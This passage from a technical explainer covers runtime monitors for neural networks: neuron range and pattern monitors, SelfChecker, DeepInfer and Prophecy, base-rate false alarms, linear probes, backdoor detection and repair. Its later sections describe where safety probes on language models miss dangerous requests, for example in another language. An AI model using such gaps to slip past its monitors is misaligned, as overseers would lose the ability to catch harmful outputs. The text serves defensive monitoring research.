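On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds. The input (0, −5) gives N11 a value of 5, though no training input gave it more than 2, and its on/off pattern still matches one from training. A range monitor would detect this input. It stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training data, here 0 to 2 for N11 and 0 to 7 for N12, and warns if any value falls outside its range. But it would miss (−1, 0), where both values are zero and therefore in range.

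In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) used the ranges of neurons' values to complete a proof about a network developed by Audi, which receives camera images and computes the next point a car should drive to. A proof that starts from the pixels has to cover every possible image, including ones without any texture, so the solver finds counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic. The researchers therefore started from a layer near the output and assumed that each neuron's value stays between the lowest and highest values recorded in training, for example between −0.1 and 0.6. A monitor checks these ranges while the car drives and raises an alarm if a value falls outside its range, which means that the proof doesn't apply to the current image.

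The previous section split a proof of A ⇒ B into A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B. Here the solver proves only σ ⇒ B, and the monitor checks σ for one image at a time. The guarantee holds only for images that satisfy σ, but it requires no proof about the early layers, which contain most of the network's neurons.

Separate ranges can be too loose because they allow combinations of values that never occurred together in the training data. In the four-neuron network, the input (3, 4) gives N11 = 0 and N12 = 7. Both values are in range, but they differ by 7, and the largest difference in the training data was 6. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the ranges of differences between neighbouring neurons.

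### Making room for small changes

When Cheng tried such monitors on a small race track in a laboratory, slight changes in lighting and similar effects caused too many false alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020), he widens the stored set before the monitor is used. He treats each training input as a small box of inputs, in which every value may shift by up to a chosen amount, and calculates limits for each monitored neuron over the whole box. The box can surround the activations of an earlier layer instead of the input.

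If each coordinate of the training input (1, −1) may shift by up to 0.1 in either direction, then x1 − x2 lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and x1 + x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper limit for N11 therefore rises from 2 to 2.2. N12 could be on or off, so an on/off monitor stores both patterns. Allowing for these shifts guarantees that no input within the chosen distance of a training input causes a warning. The user has to choose the distance, and there is no theorem for determining which shifts are harmless.

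In the laboratory test, widening reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 30 images per second, that would mean a false alarm roughly every 27 seconds instead of every five. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever warned about anything.

### Asking the earlier layers

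A network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class, is an unreliable way to detect wrong predictions because it is often high even when the network is wrong. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, found that a VGG-16 network gave a probability above 80% for 63% of its wrong predictions on CIFAR-10. Their tool, SelfChecker, compares the network's prediction with the classes inferred from earlier layers. It relies on a previous observation that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in a middle layer and then changes it.

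SelfChecker stores an estimated density for every combination of layer and class. To calculate it, the tool places a small bell curve at the activations of each training example of the class and adds the curves together. The density is high where many training examples lie nearby. Using validation data, the tool also tries different combinations of layers and records which ones detect mistakes best for each predicted class. A new input then goes through four steps:

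1. The network predicts a class.
2. Each selected layer votes for the class whose density is highest at the layer's current activations.
3. If at least half of these layers disagree with the prediction, SelfChecker prepares an alarm.
4. A second vote, weighted by how often the network confuses particular classes, produces an alternative prediction. If this agrees with the network after all, SelfChecker drops the alarm. The second vote can also raise an alarm that the first one missed.

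In one example, a network classifies an image of a 6 as a 1, while the classes inferred from its three convolutional layers are 1, 6 and 6. If SelfChecker uses all three layers, two of the inferred classes differ from the prediction, so it prepares an alarm.

SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of the wrong predictions and 2.04% of the correct ones across ten combinations of network and image dataset. The share of wrong predictions it flagged ranged from 42% to 84%. Xiao and colleagues assume that inputs during deployment resemble the training and validation data, so the method isn't designed for the unfamiliar inputs that pattern and range monitors are meant to detect.

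### Rules for mistakes and conditions on the input

Prophecy also has a monitor mode, which uses a decision tree for each chosen layer, learned from inputs that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. As the network runs, each tree labels its classification "correct" or "incorrect", and the monitor outputs the majority label, or "uncertain" if there is a tie. Gopinath and colleagues found that using the stored trees directly, instead of searching through a list of rules extracted from them, reduced checking time by an average of 70%.

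*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that works backwards from a network's output. It uses weakest preconditions, an idea from conventional program verification. A weakest precondition is the least demanding condition that guarantees a given result. If a program computes y = 2x + 1 and must end with y ≥ 5, the weakest precondition is x ≥ 2. DeepInfer starts with a condition on the network's output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and calculates a condition on the values entering the last layer. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it has conditions on the network's inputs. Many combinations of inputs can lead to the same output, so the tool has to simplify the network during the calculation.

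The tool then counts how often validation data violate these conditions and uses the averages as thresholds. It compares a new input's violations with the thresholds and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. For a network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements, it performs eight checks per patient and needs no activations. However, an output of at least 0.95 only shows that the network is confident. The backward calculation can't establish that a confident prediction is right, so the link between violations and mistakes has to come from the validation data.

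Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84 on 29 networks for tabular data. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether they measure the detection of correct or incorrect predictions. If they measure the detection of correct ones, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89 on a network that is right 80% of the time.

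### A comparison on common ground

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer and compared both tools with Prophecy. The colleagues include Gopinath and Păsăreanu, who developed Prophecy. The team reproduced SelfChecker's results on the only network published with it. They reproduced DeepInfer's results for the diabetes and house-price networks, but not for the bank-customer and credit-risk networks. They had to modify SelfChecker and DeepInfer before either could run on the other's kind of data, while Prophecy handled both kinds.

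They scored the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the alarms match the mistakes perfectly, 0 if they are no better than chance and −1 if they are always wrong. They concluded that DeepInfer performed best on average by this measure.

That conclusion doesn't hold, because the published counts appear to have true and false alarms the wrong way round for two of the tools. The image network misclassified 1,955 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but the table for DeepInfer lists 3,938 true alarms, twice as many as there were mistakes to find. If the two columns trade places, the counts for DeepInfer and Prophecy match the number of mistakes for all 30 networks. The scores then change as follows:

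| Tool | Tabular data, published | Tabular data, corrected | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | – | – | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| SelfChecker | 0.33 | Unclear | 0.69 | 0.69 |

SelfChecker's counts for CIFAR-10 need no correction, but those for most of the tabular networks have a different problem. They include 538 wrong predictions for each of the 12 bank networks, although ten of these networks made only 189 to 212. The counts match the number of wrong predictions for the nine credit networks, where SelfChecker and Prophecy both average 0.18 and DeepInfer averages −0.15 on a test set of only 100 people.

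On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker found 1,244 of the network's 1,955 mistakes and raised 207 false alarms. DeepInfer, which the researchers had to attach to an inner layer for this test, found 1,492 mistakes but flagged almost half of the correct predictions. Prophecy found only 186 mistakes when it learned from ordinary training data, in which mistakes were rare. When it learned from equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, it found 1,423 but raised 1,511 false alarms. SelfChecker gave better results but took 23 minutes to check the test images, compared with 26 seconds for Prophecy.

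### Why most alarms can be false

How often an alarm is right depends partly on how often the network is wrong. As an illustration, suppose that a network makes mistakes on 2% of its inputs and that a monitor flags 90% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct predictions. For 10,000 inputs, the result is:

| Prediction | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Correct (9,800) | 490 | 9,310 |

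Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) flag actual mistakes. The network makes far more correct predictions than mistakes, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

On CIFAR-10, 86% of SelfChecker's alarms were right, partly because the network was wrong about 20% of the time. If the network were wrong 2% of the time and SelfChecker's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 inputs would produce about 127 correct alarms and 252 false ones. Xiao and colleagues encountered this effect with DAVE-2, a self-driving network. SelfChecker detected 201 of 203 cases of abnormal steering, but the F1 score they report implies about 400 false alarms, or two thirds of all alarms.

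A monitor with fixed error rates becomes less useful as the network improves, because a larger share of its alarms are false. Tests should report the number of true and false alarms at a realistic rate of network mistakes, since the detection rate alone doesn't show this share.

### Detecting a stated behaviour

Some assertions apply only in a particular situation, such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network doesn't steer far to the left". An engineer can express the second half as a limit on the output. But, as Cheng and colleagues point out, nobody can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a formula about pixels. For the Audi network, they asked people to label images and trained a small classifier to recognise such bends from the neurons of a late layer.

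Using this classifier, and taking the recorded ranges as an assumption, they proved that the network's output never points far to the left when the classifier reports a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that the output never points straight ahead in that case, and they suspect a flaw in the network. The classifier could also serve as a monitor that raises an alarm whenever it reports a right-hand bend and the output points far to the left.

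The classifier is only as reliable as its training. If it fails to recognise some bends, the proof doesn't cover them, and a monitor would miss them too. A late layer may also have lost the information the classifier needs. When Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to report traffic in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance, probably because the network didn't need this information to choose the car's path and had discarded it by that layer.

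The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation in a layer by a fixed weight, adds the products and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights describe a direction in the space of activations. Checking a single neuron is the special case in which every other neuron's weight is zero.

A two-neuron layer whose activations can be negative shows why the other weights matter. Suppose a request for dangerous information adds 1 to both activations, while a request written in French adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second.

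| Request | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dangerous and French | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A check on the first neuron would raise a false alarm for every request in French, and a check on the second would miss dangerous requests in French. A probe that adds the two activations flags both dangerous requests but not the harmless one.

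Superposition can still cause a probe to give the wrong result. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a probe for feature B with a threshold of 0.8 would miss B whenever feature A is also present, because A lowers the measurement to 0.5.

Gopinath and colleagues note that researchers use probes mostly on language models and need a separate experiment, such as an intervention on the activations, to show that the property a probe detects affects the output. In the motion and colour networks of Saha and colleagues, removing the most predictive direction hardly affected accuracy. A monitor can work without such a causal link, as long as the probe's output correlates with the behaviour. But a probe trained to detect dangerous requests from English examples may rely on their wording, and the correlation could disappear in another language or a longer conversation. A test for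 a language model therefore has to measure missed cases and false alarms on text unlike the probe's training examples.

Monitors can also look for signs of tampering. In a backdoor attack, someone manipulates the training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small sticker on a traffic sign, makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer. AntidoteRT, a tool that Gopinath and colleagues describe, uses Prophecy to learn neuron patterns from clean and manipulated inputs. It then flags new inputs that match the patterns of manipulated ones and tries to predict their correct class. This requires examples of the attack, so the developer has to know or suspect what the trigger looks like.

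### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to withhold the prediction and ask a person. In the illustration with 10,000 inputs, a person would examine 670 cases. Of the 9,330 remaining predictions, only 20 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Although most of the alarms are false, the extra review may be worthwhile for a laboratory that screens medical images.

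A moving car can't wait for a person to examine an image. Cheng suggests that after an alarm it switch to reduced functions or drive more cautiously. The car could also give more weight to its other sensors, as Cheng and colleagues propose in their work on recorded patterns. Another option is to use SelfChecker's alternative prediction, which Xiao and colleagues report can improve accuracy on datasets with ten classes. Frequent alarms may also show the developers that conditions have changed since training and that the network needs an update.

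When a network keeps making the same mistake, an engineer may want to repair it without retraining all of it. NNrepair, which Gopinath and colleagues summarise, uses Prophecy's rules as a description of correct behaviour to look for suspicious neurons and weights. It adds an unknown correction to each suspicious weight, then runs the network on examples that it should get right. This produces formulas containing the corrections, and a solver looks for correction values that satisfy all the formulas.

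In the four-neuron network, suppose that (1, 0.3) should belong to class 2 and that the suspicious weight is the 0.1 from N12 to N22. With an unknown correction d, the requirements are:

```
for (1, 0.3):   N22 = −0.35 + 1.3·(0.1 + d)  >  N21 = 0.09     so d > 0.24 (rounded)
for (1, 0):     N22 = −0.5 + (0.1 + d)       ≤  N21 = 0.3      so d ≤ 0.7
```

The second line keeps (1, 0) in class 1. A correction of 0.3 satisfies both requirements, and the other four inputs from the earlier example also keep their classes.

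### After the network changes

This small repair breaks the rule {N11 ≥ 1, N12 ≤ 2} ⇒ class 1, which held for every input of the original network. The input (1.5, 0.5) still gives N11 = 1 and N12 = 2, but now N21 = 0.1 and N22 = 0.3, so the network predicts class 2. The rule {N11 on, N12 off} ⇒ class 1 still holds, because the changed weight has no effect when N12 is zero. None of the original five inputs violates the first rule, so the engineer would have to try to prove it again to discover that it fails.

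The recorded ranges for N11 and N12 remain valid because the repair didn't change the weights leading to the first layer. Retraining the whole network usually makes such ranges invalid. If retraining swapped N11 and N12, as in the example in the first section, the old monitor would raise an alarm on the training input (4, 3) although no prediction had changed, because one neuron would have a value of 7 where its recorded range allows at most 2. A probe would have a similar problem, because its weights would apply to the wrong neurons.

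New data can make a monitor less reliable even if the network stays the same. A car that begins to drive in another country may encounter unfamiliar road markings that its network handles well, so a range monitor built from the old data would raise false alarms. Adding the new images to that data would stop the false alarms, but if the network handles some of those images badly, the monitor would stop warning about them too. Someone therefore has to check the network's predictions against correct labels before adding the images. Thresholds for detecting wrong predictions also need new labels, because both the network's error rate and the monitor's false alarm rate may have changed.
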